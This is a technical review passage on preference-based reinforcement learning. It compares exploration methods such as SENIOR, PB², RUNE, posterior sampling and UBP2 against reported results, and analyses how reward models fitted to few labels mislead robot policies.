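| MRN | 50% | 54% |
| RUNE | 56% | 60% |
| MRN with RUNE | 59% | 70% |
| PEBBLE with SENIOR | 76% | 86% |
| MRN with SENIOR | 88% | 97% |

The standard error of a difference between two of these averages is again about 10 points, so SENIOR's 33-point gain over PEBBLE is unlikely to be due to chance. Tuning may explain a little of the gain, because Ni and colleagues tried three decay rates for the bonus and reported the best, while PEBBLE has no such setting.

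The SENIOR paper also varies the number of labels on two tasks. On the door lock task, SENIOR with MRN reached nearly 100% success with 250 labels, while the other methods needed 1,000 or more. With 10% of labels wrong, though, performance fell sharply, even when SENIOR's selection method chose the queries.

Query selection and exploration each improved on MRN when used alone, and combining them worked best. Selection mattered most for the door lock task and exploration for the handle-pressing task. The gain from selection is a little puzzling, because Ni and colleagues designed it to make pairs easier for people to judge, and how hard a pair is to judge doesn't affect a scripted teacher. Clips with more movement may contain more information about the task. If people also make fewer mistakes on them, the benefit could be larger with a human teacher, but nobody labelled clips by hand in these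 experiments.

Maps of the hand's positions on the door-lock task support the account of exploration. By 200,000 steps, SENIOR's agent had concentrated its movements around the lock, while RUNE's had not clearly done so.

Finally, Ni and colleagues trained policies in a simulation adjusted to resemble their laboratory, then tested the policy from each method's best run 20 times on a real robot arm.

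| Task | PEBBLE | Best method without SENIOR | MRN with SENIOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open a door | 50% | 55% | 85% |
| Close a door | 45% | 100% | 100% |
| Open a box | 30% | 55% | 90% |
| Close a box | 10% | 35% | 60% |

All the learning took place in simulation, so the real-arm test measures how well the finished policies transfer. Every method opened the door at least 95% of the time in simulation, and the gap between them appeared only on the real arm. Wider experience around the object may have made SENIOR's policy more tolerant of camera measurement errors, though the test can't confirm that.

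### Goals that no clip has shown

SENIOR's bonus does little to encourage the agent to visit places that no labelled clip has shown, because their ratio is near zero however rarely the agent has been to them. In the corridor, if the labelled walks all stayed within 4 cells of the start, the bonus would keep drawing the agent back to those cells and away from the goal at 8.

The danger is smaller because the agent explores for novelty during 9,000 steps of pre-training, and because later queries come from the whole replay buffer, so the teacher can still see an accidental visit to the goal. On a small table, a selection rule that favours large movements will probably soon pick a clip that passes near the object. None of the six tasks puts the goal where early clips are unlikely to show it, so SENIOR's performance in that case is untested.

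Driss and colleagues constructed such a case for QPA. On a flat navigation task, QPA and their own method, PB², started with the same four labels and learned to favour the same inferior region in the upper left. After 20 labels, QPA was still in that region, while PB² had reached the area of high reward.

PB² trains three agents at once. One of them, the anchor, maximises only the learned reward. The other two, the explorers, also get a bonus, which is larger when a classifier can confidently identify the agent from the state it visited. This leads the agents to visit different states. Each explorer gets the bonus only while its estimated return is at least 90% of the anchor's, and PB² suspends the bonus for a while after every update of the reward model.

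The numerical results are less clear than the demonstration. The table gives average returns over five runs, where higher is better.

| Task and number of labels | PB² | QPA | PEBBLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation, 4 | −211 | −406 | −324 |
| Navigation, 6 | −141 | −285 | −156 |
| Navigation, 10 | −127 | −112 | −165 |
| Point maze, 8 | 19 | 31 | 33 |
| Point maze, 20 | 146 | 111 | 98 |

PB² did worst in the maze with 8 labels and best with 20, but many of the differences were smaller than the variation between runs. On locomotion with a perfect teacher, PB² and QPA performed about equally. PB² did better than QPA when the teacher answered at random on pairs whose returns were within 10% of each other. On the walker with this teacher, PB² scored about 750 and QPA about 400, probably because clips from different agents are easier to tell apart.

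The 90% rule also limits how far PB² can explore. In the corridor, an explorer that walks right gives up the learned reward on the left. Its return soon drops below the threshold, the bonus stops, and it goes back to maximising the same reward as the anchor. The population can find alternatives that give up little return under the current reward model, but reaching a distant goal may mean giving up a lot.

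The proximal policy exploration of Zhu and colleagues is even more local, because the agent explores only close to what it already does. An earlier version, *Optimizing Reward Models with Proximal Policy Exploration in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, also concentrates feedback near the current policy. An agent settled 3 cells to the left of the start would try the neighbouring cells, but nothing would lead it across the start to the far side.

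### Long tasks with sparse rewards

In a long task, the agent may have to get through several stages before it earns any reward. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Preference-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Exploration*, propose LOPE, which does without a reward model and has the agent follow its best attempts so far. The teacher compares each new trajectory with a stored set of favourites, and the program keeps the best eight. Every round of training then has two steps. The first improves the policy using the environment's own sparse reward, so LOPE is not purely preference-based. The second moves the policy towards the favourites by reducing this distance between a new trajectory $\tau$ and a favourite $\upsilon$:

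$$d(\tau,\upsilon) = \mathbb{E}\big[k(s_\tau, s_\tau')\big] - 2\,\mathbb{E}\big[k(s_\tau, s_\upsilon)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[k(s_\upsilon, s_\upsilon')\big]$$

The function $k$ measures the similarity of two states, and each average is over states drawn at random from the trajectories named in the subscripts. If both trajectories visit the same states equally often, the terms cancel and the distance is zero. If no state in one trajectory resembles any state in the other, the middle term vanishes and the distance is large.

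Wang and colleagues compare whole trajectories because a rare trip to somewhere new barely changes the average over all the agent's visits, most of which are near the start while it is still learning. As a favourite trajectory, the same trip becomes one of eight examples for the agent to follow, and the agent can explore further from where the trip ended.

They prove a lower bound on the improvement in return $J$ from one round:

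$$J(\pi_{k+1}) - J(\pi_k) \;\ge\; \frac{\Delta}{1-\gamma} - \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_k}{(1-\gamma)^2} - \frac{2\beta\gamma\,\epsilon_b}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

The first term is the benefit of following favourites whose actions beat the current policy's by at least $\Delta$ on average. The other two terms are worst-case losses. Here $\delta$ is the size of policy change allowed in each step, and $\beta$ measures how far the new policy still is from the favourites. The largest advantage or disadvantage of any single action is $\epsilon_k$ under the current policy and $\epsilon_b$ under the favourites' policy. The bound is very loose, so the case for LOPE rests on its experiments. Since $\Delta$ cannot exceed $\epsilon_k$, at $\gamma = 0.99$ the first loss alone outweighs the benefit unless $\delta$ is below about 0.00005, whereas algorithms of this type commonly use 0.01.

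One of these was a grid of 26 by 36 cells where the agent had to pick up a key, open a door and reach a treasure, with no reward before the treasure. LOPE learned this faster than any other method in the comparison. It never found the treasure without the preference step, and it found the treasure but learned slowly without the ordinary improvement step. In another experiment, a four-legged robot had to learn to walk and then find its way through a maze. LOPE succeeded most often, while PEBBLE never earned a reward, despite its pre-training.

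However, LOPE's simulated teacher relied on waypoints that Wang and colleagues placed along the route by hand, such as the two corners of the maze and the target. It preferred trajectories that passed the more distant waypoints, so its answers described the way to the goal. A person who can see the maze could give similar answers, but not someone who doesn't know the route. The method also needs many answers, because it compares every new trajectory with all eight favourites. A round of 20 new trajectories would take 160 comparisons, although the number of new trajectories falls as training goes on.

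*SPEAR* deals with the same circular problem, in which useful comparisons require relevant behaviour, which in turn requires a reward. The agent first follows a rough reward, which a vision-language model has written as a program using measurements such as the distance from the hand to the object. When the agent stops improving on that reward, it switches to the one learned from preferences. The program also interrupts the learned policy with stretches of random action, which become rarer as training continues. An ablation with a simulated teacher shows the effect of each part.

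| Exploration method | Success midway | Success at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 2% | 25% |
| Random stretches only | 26% | 74% |
| Rough reward only | 40% | 67% |
| Both | 93% | 88% |

Random action requires no extra resources or assumptions about the task, yet by itself it nearly tripled the final success rate. The rough reward helped the agent start making progress sooner. On a real robot, the full method learned to open a drawer in 18,200 steps, about five hours of movement, with 720 comparisons. A person had to reset the drawer after every episode.

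*UBP2* uses planning to find new behaviour. The agent learns to predict the results of its actions, simulates many possible sequences, and carries out the first step of the most promising one before planning again. A sequence's score rises with its predicted reward and with how much the agent's models disagree about what would happen. This can lead the agent to try a drawer handle before any clip has shown one, because it can't yet predict what pulling the handle will do. But unpredictable movements can be as irrelevant as new ones, so the score also includes the agent's uncertainty about the reward. On robot-arm tasks, the method learned from fewer steps on average than methods that don't plan, and it succeeded earlier on most tasks.

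## Exploring where the learned reward is uncertain

Many reward functions can fit the same preference labels. An agent can explore this uncertainty by trying behaviour on which these candidates disagree, so that the next labels can rule some of them out. A novelty bonus instead sends the agent to states it has rarely visited, whether or not the candidates disagree there.

Exploring where the learned reward is uncertain can conflict with exploring novel states. Suppose a robot arm has often pushed a cup to the edge of the table, but the teacher has never seen a clip of it. A novelty bonus gives the agent no reason to go back, since the edge is familiar. But if the candidate reward functions still predict different rewards there, an agent that seeks reward uncertainty would return and produce a clip worth asking the teacher about. The same agent would skip an unvisited corner of the workspace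 if every candidate predicted a low reward there.

### The feedback trap

An agent that ignores this uncertainty can get stuck on one kind of behaviour. It maximises the current reward model, so its new clips all show behaviour that already scores highly, and the teacher can only rank those clips against each other. The labels improve the reward estimates for that behaviour, the policy follows the model more closely, and the next clips are even more alike. Driss and colleagues argue that this can happen even to QPA, which takes its queries from the agent's latest behaviour.

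An agent can fail to explore even when all its labels are correct. In the corridor, suppose the nearby reward on the left is worth 3, and the far end on the right is worth either 10, with a probability of 20%, or nothing. The far end is worth 2 on average, so an agent that maximises the average goes left every time. Both candidate rewards predict the same labels for walks that stay on the left, so the probability is still 20% after 1,000 labels. Compared with an agent that knows the truth, this one loses an average of 1.4 per walk, no matter how many walks it takes.

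The reward model would also look excellent by the usual measure, because it would predict nearly every label correctly.

### RUNE: a bonus for disagreement

The most direct remedy is to reward the agent for going where the candidates disagree. Liang, Shu and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, do this with a method called RUNE, which trains the policy on

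$$r_t = \hat r_{\text{mean}}(s_t,a_t) + \beta_t\, \hat r_{\text{std}}(s_t,a_t), \qquad \beta_t = \beta_0(1-\rho)^t$$

Here $\hat r_{\text{mean}}$ and $\hat r_{\text{std}}$ are the mean and standard deviation of the predictions of three reward models. The models learn from the same labels and differ only in their random starting weights and the order in which they see the data. Their predictions should converge where the teacher has judged many similar clips, so the bonus should vanish there. RUNE needs no extra models, because PEBBLE already trains three. The program also recomputes the bonus when it relabels the replay buffer.

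The weight $\beta_t$ starts at 0.05 and shrinks at a rate $\rho$ of 0.001, 0.0001 or 0.00001 per training step, so it halves about every 700, 7,000 or 70,000 steps. At the fastest rate, it is close to zero after 10,000 steps, the interval between feedback sessions in these experiments.

The bonus is small from the start. In the corridor, the standard deviation at the far end is 4, so a weight of 0.05 raises the far end's value only from 2 to 2.2, and the agent still goes left. The weight would have to exceed 0.25 to change that. RUNE's predictions lie between −1 and 1, so the standard deviation of three of them is at most about 1.2, and the bonus is at most about 0.06 per step. A bonus that small can change the agent's choice between actions with nearly equal learned rewards, but not when one reward is clearly higher.

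RUNE also calculates the bonus only for steps in the replay buffer. If the arm has never touched the drawer handle, the critic can only extrapolate a bonus for touching it from nearby states. This makes RUNE better suited to repeating rare behaviour that the teacher hasn't judged than to finding new behaviour.

Liang and colleagues compared RUNE with three other bonuses, each added to PEBBLE on robot-arm tasks.

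| Bonus | What it measures |
|---|---|
| State entropy | Distance from the current state to its $k$-th nearest neighbour among stored states |
| Curiosity | Error of a network that predicts the next state |
| Dynamics disagreement | Variance among five such networks |
| RUNE | Standard deviation among three reward models |

All four bonuses helped PEBBLE learn in fewer steps, and RUNE helped most on every task Liang and colleagues compared. The comparison was reasonably fair, since each bonus had the same starting weight and the same choice of decay rates, and the paper reported the best result for each. PEBBLE without a bonus had no decay rate to tune, so the results may slightly overstate its disadvantage.

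They also tested whether RUNE needs fewer labels. The table shows final success rates in per cent, with standard deviations over five runs.

| Task | Labels (fewer / more) | PEBBLE, fewer | RUNE, fewer | PEBBLE, more | RUNE, more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer open | 5,000 / 10,000 | 94 ± 8 | 99 ± 2 | 98 ± 8 | 100 ± 0 |
| Sweep into | 5,000 / 10,000 | 80 ± 8 | 90 ± 14 | 80 ± 40 | 100 ± 0 |
| Door unlock | 2,500 / 5,000 | 64 ± 45 | 80 ± 40 | 66 ± 42 | 80 ± 40 |
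| Door open | 2,000 / 4,000 | 90 ± 20 | 100 ± 0 | 100 ± 0 | 100 ± 0 |
| Door close | 500 / 1,000 | 80 ± 40 | 100 ± 0 | 100 ± 0 | 100 ± 0 |
| Window close | 500 / 1,000 | 86 ± 28 | 99 ± 2 | 94 ± 8 | 100 ± 0 |

With the smaller label budgets, RUNE averaged 95% success over the six tasks, while PEBBLE averaged 90% with twice as many labels. RUNE also raised the success rate of PrefPPO, an on-policy method, at pressing a button from 35% to 51% with 10,000 labels and from 46% to 64% with 20,000.

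The individual gains are weak evidence. Four complete successes and one complete failure give exactly 80 ± 40, so RUNE's 20-point lead at closing the door with 500 labels probably comes from one failed run of PEBBLE. The consistency is more persuasive, because RUNE was never worse in these comparisons.

RUNE's learned reward for opening a door was closer to the true reward than PEBBLE's on states visited by a random policy. This suggests that RUNE's labels covered more of the task. Increasing the ensemble from three models to five or seven made little difference. Three models may capture the uncertainty well enough, or the extra models may mostly repeat the same predictions.

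Other researchers found smaller and less consistent gains. In the robot-arm tests by Ni and colleagues, RUNE's small average lead over PEBBLE could easily have been due to chance. RUNE did much better at opening a window (60% against 20%) but much worse at locking a door (54% against 82%). On the two navigation tasks of Driss and colleagues, RUNE had a lower average return than PEBBLE at six of the eight label budgets, which ranged from 4 to 20 labels.

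### Posterior sampling

An exploration bonus needs a weight, and a good weight depends on how much the unknown behaviour might be worth. Posterior sampling avoids having to choose one. The learner keeps a posterior, which is a probability distribution over possible reward functions. Before each episode it draws one reward function at random, and the agent acts as if that were the true one.

In the corridor, one draw in five makes the far end worth 10, and the agent then walks right. Assume that a single trip and the comparison after it reveal what the far end is worth. If it is worth nothing, the agent loses 3 by making the trip. If it is worth 10, the agent walks left an average of four times before its first trip and loses 7 each time. On average, an agent that explores therefore loses 8 in total, while one that never explores loses more than that within six walks.

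With posterior sampling, the agent also ignores uncertainty that can't affect its choice. The robot in the earlier example could not tell whether kicking a cabinet was worth −5 or −50. Kicking is a bad choice under either reward, so the robot won't try it whichever one it samples. A bonus for disagreement makes kicking more attractive, even if not enough to change what the robot does.

Novoseller, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, adapted the method to comparisons. Their algorithm repeats four steps:

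1. Draw two possible rewards, each with a possible model of how the environment responds to actions.
2. Compute the best policy for each draw.
3. Run each policy for one episode and ask the teacher which episode was better.
4. Update the distributions over rewards and environments.

If the posterior is wide, the two policies tend to differ and the agent explores. As it narrows, both policies approach the best one.

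The following formula shows why unvisited places stay interesting. In one version of the algorithm, the reward is a list with one number for each combination of state and action. The posterior is a normal distribution whose covariance is proportional to $M^{-1}$, where

$$M = I + \sum_i x_i x_i^{\top}$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix, and $x_i$ lists how much more often each combination occurred in one episode of comparison $i$ than in the other. Suppose that in each of 24 comparisons, the two episodes differ only by one visit to the same cell. The matrix entry for that cell rises from 1 to 25, so the standard deviation of its reward falls to a fifth of the value for an unvisited cell. The unvisited cell's distribution stays wide, so eventually a draw gives it a high enough reward for the agent to go there.

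Novoseller and colleagues tested the algorithm on small problems, with 100 runs each. One of them, RiverSwim, is much like the corridor. It has six states, a small reward that is easy to find and a larger one that takes persistence to reach. The algorithm did much better than an earlier preference-based method and was competitive with posterior sampling that received the true numerical rewards. On RiverSwim, most versions of the algorithm did best when the teacher made some mistakes, because perfectly consistent answers made it harder to escape the small reward. An occasional wrong answer presumably kept the posterior from narrowing too soon.

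These problems each had at most 300 state-action pairs. A neural network's exact posterior can't be computed in practice, so methods for robots usually use an ensemble and treat each member as a sample from the posterior.

### Ensembles that agree too much

Driss and colleagues tested whether this substitute works. They trained three agents at once, each with its own reward network from an ordinary ensemble. If the networks were draws from the posterior, the agents should have spread out over every region that might still be the best.

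The three agents didn't spread out much. On a flat square with the goal in one corner, the three learned rewards looked very similar, and the agents' paths overlapped heavily. On locomotion tasks, they did about as well as QPA, which uses a single reward model and doesn't try to represent uncertainty.

A likely reason is that the networks learn from the same labels, so they tend to extrapolate to unfamiliar behaviour in the same way. This may also harm query selection.

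Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, tested whether an ensemble of language models that judge summaries disagrees most where it is most wrong. They trained an artificial teacher on a large set of human choices and treated its probabilities as correct for every new pair of summaries. The rank correlation between the ensemble's disagreement and its error was at most 0.36, where 1 would be perfect. In a separate test with human labels, choosing 4,096 comparisons by disagreement worked no better than choosing them at random.

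Yet the ensemble's average predictions were well calibrated. When it predicted 70%, it was right about 70% of the time, but it was poor at identifying which errors more data could correct. Gleave and Irving suspect that its members were too similar because they all started from the same pre-trained language model. Robot reward networks usually start from random weights, so this explanation does not directly apply to them.

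*Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) reports the opposite. With a fixed set of recordings, different random starting weights were enough to produce diverse reward functions. Both findings could be right, because reward functions can differ in many places and still have nearly the same best policy. A fixed set of recordings also contains varied behaviour whatever the reward models predict, while an agent that gathers its own experience depends on the ensemble for that variety.

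### PB²: keeping the agents apart

PB² relies on its classifier bonus for variety, not on an ensemble. Its three agents share one reward model $\hat r$, which the anchor maximises alone, while explorer $i$ maximises

$$\hat r(s,a) + w \log q(i \mid s)$$

Here $q(i \mid s)$ is the probability that the classifier gives to explorer $i$ in state $s$. If the classifier can't distinguish the explorers, it gives each a probability of 1/3, and the logarithm is about −1.1. If it gives explorer $i$ a probability of 1, the logarithm is 0. Before any rescaling, the bonus therefore penalizes an explorer for visiting the same places as the others. The weight $w$ is 0.25 for locomotion and 0.5 for navigation.

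The bonus pauses for about 5,000 steps after each update of the reward model. After every feedback session, the program copies the anchor's policy and critic into the explorers, so all three start again from the same behaviour. Removing this copying clearly reduced performance.

As written, the rule that an explorer loses the bonus if its return falls below 90% of the anchor's depends on the reward's zero point, which comparisons of equally long clips cannot determine. If the anchor earns 10, an explorer can earn up to 1 less and keep the bonus. If a constant raises every return by 90, the same explorer can earn up to 10 less, although the task and the labels have not changed. If the anchor's return is negative, the explorer has to do better than the anchor to keep it.

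Maps of the agents' paths through the maze show the population escaping the inferior region where QPA got stuck. By 12 labels, one PB² agent had found a better path. The teacher could then compare it with the other two agents' worse behaviour, and by 16 labels the updated reward model had led all three agents to take the new path. The population works because one agent's success is enough to give the teacher a comparison that corrects the shared reward.

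The table shows average returns over five runs, where higher is better. "Ensemble sampling" is the test with three agents and separate reward networks.

| Task and labels | RUNE | Ensemble sampling | QPA | PB² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation, 4 | −360 | −321 | −406 | −211 |
| Navigation, 6 | −205 | −168 | −285 | −141 |
| Navigation, 8 | −251 | −214 | −235 | −179 |
| Navigation, 10 | −147 | −116 | −112 | −127 |
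| Maze, 8 | 36 | 30 | 31 | 19 |
| Maze, 12 | 58 | 73 | 64 | 85 |
| Maze, 16 | 66 | 118 | 116 | 132 |
| Maze, 20 | 90 | 107 | 111 | 146 |

PB² had the highest average at every label budget except 8 in the maze and 10 in navigation. Its lead over QPA is clearest with 4 labels in navigation and 20 in the maze, where it is about 2.5 times the standard error.

With 16 labels in the maze, QPA averaged 116 and PB² 132, a difference of about one standard error. The difference should be much larger if QPA usually stayed trapped. So QPA can get trapped, as the maps show, but this is probably not the typical outcome, even in this maze.

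The claim that ordinary ensembles add almost nothing also looks a little too strong. Ensemble sampling averaged better than QPA on navigation with 4, 6 and 8 labels, though the runs varied too much to be certain. It also beat RUNE at seven of the eight budgets.

On locomotion, PB²'s advantage over QPA may not come from exploration, since it appeared only when the teacher labelled close pairs at random. Clips from different agents are less often close, so the teacher gives fewer random answers. Ensemble sampling did not protect against random answers in this way, which is further evidence that its agents behaved alike.

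On the walker, three or four agents worked best. Two agents started well but finished lower, and five did no better, perhaps because the ten queries in a session had to cover too many policies. Driss and colleagues left out robot-arm tasks because these usually need thousands of queries, so they didn't test whether a population of agents would find a drawer handle sooner.

### UBP2: planning towards uncertainty

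*UBP2* (the name stands for Uncertainty-Balanced Preference Planning) did use robot-arm tasks. Its planner scores each imagined sequence of $H$ actions by

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \gamma^t\big(\mu^r_t + w_r\sigma^r_t + w_d\sigma^d_t\big) + \gamma^H\big(\mu^q_H + w_q\sigma^q_H\big)$$

Here $\mu^r_t$ is the expected reward at each step, and $\mu^q_H$ is the expected return after the sequence ends. The other terms are bonuses for uncertainty about the reward ($\sigma^r_t$), the environment's dynamics ($\sigma^d_t$) and the return after the sequence ends ($\sigma^q_H$). The program measures each uncertainty by how much the predictions of an ensemble's members differ, and it adjusts the three weights $w$ during training.

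To choose each action, the planner simulates 512 seven-step action sequences, keeps the best 64, and generates new sequences similar to those. It does this for six rounds, so it simulates about 21,500 steps for each step the robot takes. Once the agent has used up its labels, it stops planning and follows an ordinary learned policy.

The experiments covered ten tasks, with a million environment steps and budgets of 500 to 10,000 scripted labels. Success rates are averaged over all of training, after dropping the best and worst quarter of the runs. Agents that succeed earlier therefore score higher. For example, an agent that fails for the first 300,000 steps and then always succeeds scores 70. These scores are not comparable with the final success rates reported for RUNE and SENIOR. The table shows five of the tasks and the average of all ten.

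| Task | UBP2 | Planner without uncertainty | RUNE | MRN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer open | 77.7 | 43.7 | 35.9 | 38.1 |
| Door unlock | 85.8 | 85.2 | 56.1 | 65.6 |
| Coffee button | 86.2 | 75.3 | 90.4 | 87.7 |
| Sweep into | 36.4 | 1.1 | 35.5 | 28.3 |
| Hammer | 29.9 | 14.8 | 4.6 | 7.5 |
| Average of ten tasks | 76.1 | 62.6 | 60.8 | 61.6 |

On average, the planner without uncertainty scored about the same as RUNE and MRN, which do not plan, so planning alone added almost nothing. The gain of more than 13 points came from the uncertainty bonuses and a new rule for choosing queries. It was largest for sweeping (35 points) and opening the drawer (34 points). Hammering and sweeping remained difficult even with budgets of 10,000 and 5,000 labels, and UBP2 was hardly better than RUNE at sweeping.

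Some of UBP2's gain may come from tuning. The researchers chose a planning horizon of 7 or 11 steps separately for each task, and on the sweeping task UBP2 scored 36.4 with a horizon of 7 but 15.0 with 11. RUNE and MRN have no planning horizon to tune. Methods that don't plan also did better than UBP2 on the running cheetah, one of two locomotion tasks where the agent saw images instead of measurements.

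To see which parts mattered, the researchers removed them in different combinations.

| Bonuses in the planner | New query rule | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| Reward, dynamics, value | Yes | 76.1 |
| Dynamics, value | Yes | 75.5 |
| Reward, dynamics | Yes | 74.3 |
| Reward, value | Yes | 69.8 |
| Value | Yes | 72.5 |
| Dynamics | Yes | 70.8 |
| Reward | Yes | 67.7 |
| Reward, dynamics, value | No | 69.3 |
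| None | No | 62.6 |

Removing the reward bonus lowered performance by only 0.6 points, while removing the dynamics bonus lowered it by 6.3 and removing the new query rule by 6.8. Judging by the standard errors for the individual tasks, the uncertainty in each of these differences is about 4 points, so the two larger drops are suggestive and the smallest is indistinguishable from zero. The effect of removing the reward bonus also varied by task. The score for opening a door rose from 70.7 to 84.5, while the score for opening the drawer fell from 77.7 to 68.3.

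The ablation suggests that, in this system, reward uncertainty helps more with choosing queries than with guiding exploration. It doesn't show that reward uncertainty is useless, because the query rule also uses the reward ensemble. The value ensemble also learns from the predicted rewards, so its disagreement already includes some of the disagreement about the reward.

Even that conclusion needs care, because the query rule measures uncertainty in an odd way. For each pair of clips, every reward model predicts the probability that the first clip wins, and the program scores the pair by adding the mean and standard deviation of these predictions. If three models all predict 95%, the score is 0.95. If they predict 5%, 5% and 95%, it is 0.77. If the same clips were in the opposite order, the predictions would be 95%, 95% and 5%, and the score would be 1.07. The order of the clips can therefore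 determine whether a pair the models disagree on ranks above one they agree on. The rule still beat selection by disagreement or entropy on the difficult tasks where the researchers compared them, though the reason isn't clear from the formula alone.

### Whether reward uncertainty is the right guide

RUNE's modest gains and the UBP2 ablation could mean either that disagreement about the reward is a poor guide to exploration, or that it is a good guide but ordinary ensembles measure it badly. The ablation cannot separate these explanations, because removing a badly measured bonus would also do little harm.

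Another test in *UBP2* suggests that the uncertainty estimates are hard to interpret. After training, the researchers reversed the bonuses so that the planner avoided uncertain behaviour. The agent's score fell from 77.7 to 30.8 for opening the drawer and from 36.4 to 6.4 for sweeping. A well-trained agent should lose little by avoiding risky or unfamiliar actions, so the models' predictions apparently still differed for much of the behaviour that the tasks required. The researchers take this as a sign that their estimates are useful for exploring but do not measure risk reliably.

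The best evidence that better uncertainty estimates help comes from language models. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) uses an ensemble of 100 reward estimates, each with two networks of its own. One network learns from the labels, and the other keeps its random starting weights. Each estimate adds the outputs of its two networks to a shared prediction. The trained network learns to cancel the random one's effect on familiar answers, so the 100 estimates agree there. They still differ on unfamiliar answers, where the trained network has not learned to do this. Ordinary ensembles have no such mechanism for maintaining disagreement.

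For each prompt, the language model generated 16 answers, and the program selected for comparison the pair on which the 100 estimates varied most. In a task to classify a comment's sentiment, the least informative pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", while the most informative was "positive" and "Neutral." With fewer than 20,000 simulated choices, the method performed as well as a standard method that had used 200,000.

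Uncertainty estimates account for only part of that tenfold saving. The standard method collected all its labels on the untrained model's outputs, whereas the new one updated the model as labels arrived, which alone saved many labels. Adding uncertainty estimates brought another large improvement. *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (2024) also supports using uncertainty. Its best agent combined posterior sampling with a network designed to represent uncertainty, and it outperformed agents that had only a single reward estimate.

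Exploration is easier for a language model than for a robot, however. A language model can write a very different answer immediately, so the program only has to pick out an informative pair from the 16 answers. A robot arm must first carry out the informative behaviour, which may take a long sequence of precise movements. Better uncertainty estimates would show that the handle is worth trying but not how to grasp it. This may be why UBP2's performance fell more without its dynamics bonus than without its reward bonus.

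The results suggest that poor uncertainty estimates are a large part of the problem. Posterior sampling works on small problems where the learner can calculate its uncertainty, but it loses most of its variety when an ordinary ensemble replaces that calculation. Language models benefit from ensembles designed to keep their members disagreeing. A direct test would run PB²'s agents or UBP2's planner on a drawer-opening task, using an ensemble with fixed random networks. Neither paper includes this test.

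## How a reward model trained on few labels misleads the policy

An agent that explores well soon reaches states that the labels don't cover, where its only reward signal is the reward model's extrapolation. With a few hundred labels, that extrapolation can be badly wrong, and policy training tends to steer the agent toward behavior whose reward the model overestimates.

### From a few labels to a wrong action

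A model overfits when it learns accidental details of its training data that don't hold elsewhere. Reward networks can easily do this when labels are few. *SURF* (Park, Seo and colleagues, 2022), for example, fits a network with more than 65,000 adjustable weights to as few as 50 labels.

The loss function makes overfitting worse. It never reaches zero, so training on error-free labels keeps widening the gap $d$ between the total estimated rewards of the chosen clip and the rejected one. *STAR* (Bai, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) calls the objective ill-posed for this reason. The network can widen the gap with any feature that separates the chosen clips from the rejected ones, whether or not the teacher cared about it.

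Suppose a robot arm is learning to open a drawer, and its elbow happens to be high in most of the preferred clips. The reward model then assigns somewhat higher reward when the elbow is high. No clip shows the elbow at its highest, but the model extrapolates and assigns that position a reward of 1 per step, the maximum it can output, while pulling the drawer gets 0.6. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the critic learns a value of 100 for holding the elbow up and 60 for pulling. The policy therefore raises the elbow and doesn't open the drawer.

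*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) studied such errors systematically. Irrelevant features, wrong labels and missing information about the state all made the errors worse. In general, optimising a mistaken reward drove the policy away from the behaviour in the training data and towards behaviour with high learned reward but low true reward.

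The critic adds its own error. Suppose two movements are each worth 10, and the critic is equally likely to overestimate or underestimate each by 2.

| Estimate for A | Estimate for B | Higher estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 12 | 8 | 12 |
| 8 | 12 | 12 |
| 8 | 8 | 8 |
| **Average: 10** | **Average: 10** | **Average: 11** |

Each estimate is right on average, but the higher of the two is 1 too high on average. With ten movements instead of two, the highest estimate averages almost 12. Training an actor to choose whatever the critic rates highly has the same effect as taking the maximum.

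The critic also learns from its own estimates, since its target for each action is the reward plus $\gamma$ times the estimated value of the next state. If taking the maximum adds 1 at every step, the bias $b$ settles where $b = \gamma(b + 1)$, giving $b = 99$ when $\gamma = 0.99$. This is an extreme case because it assumes new errors of the same size keep appearing. Standard algorithms reduce the bias by training two critics and using the lower estimate, but both critics learn from the same reward model, so a reward that is mistakenly high raises both estimates.

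In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent that overestimates an action's value tends to correct the estimate by trying the action and receiving a low reward. When a learned reward model overestimates the reward, the agent tries the action and receives the same mistaken reward again. Only a new label can correct the error, and none are available once the labeling budget has run out.

Bai and colleagues measured the critic's overestimation on the running cheetah by comparing its average estimate over 10,000 states with the return the policy earned under the true reward. The critic overestimated by 32% in SURF and by 25% in Meta-Reward-Net (MRN). Some of this gap may reflect a difference in scale between the learned and true rewards, because preference labels do not determine the reward's scale.

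### When the reward changes under the critic

Relabelling updates the stored rewards immediately, but the critic's weights still encode returns under the old reward model. Suppose that model gave a crouching walker 0.5 per step, so with a discount factor of 0.99 the critic values a permanent crouch at 50. After new labels, crouching earns 0 and standing earns 0.1 per step, which makes permanent standing worth 10. The critic's new target for staying in the crouch is $0 + 0.99 \times 50 = 49.5$. Each full round of updates removes 1% of the remaining error, so it takes 161 rounds before the critic values crouching below standing.

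In practice the change is even slower, because the targets come from a lagging copy of the critic. With the settings of Park and colleagues, the copy moves 0.5% of the way towards the critic at every second update. Even if the critic fitted its targets perfectly, crouching would keep the higher estimated value for about 64,000 updates. At one update per environment step, that is more than three times the interval between feedback sessions on the walker. Meanwhile the agent keeps producing clips of crouching for the teacher to judge. Most errors should fade sooner, because few behaviours can be held forever like this crouch.

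*Inverse Preference Learning* (2023) reports a related problem in a method without a separate reward network. The method's reward is implicit in the critic and changes throughout training, which sometimes makes learning less stable than it is with a fixed reward.

A policy can also score well at the end of training despite errors in the reward model, because the labels mainly corrected the mistakes that this policy ran into. A more demanding test is to freeze the reward model and train a new policy from scratch. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, found that this retraining can fail, and that how badly it fails depends on the design of the reward model and the trajectories it learned from.

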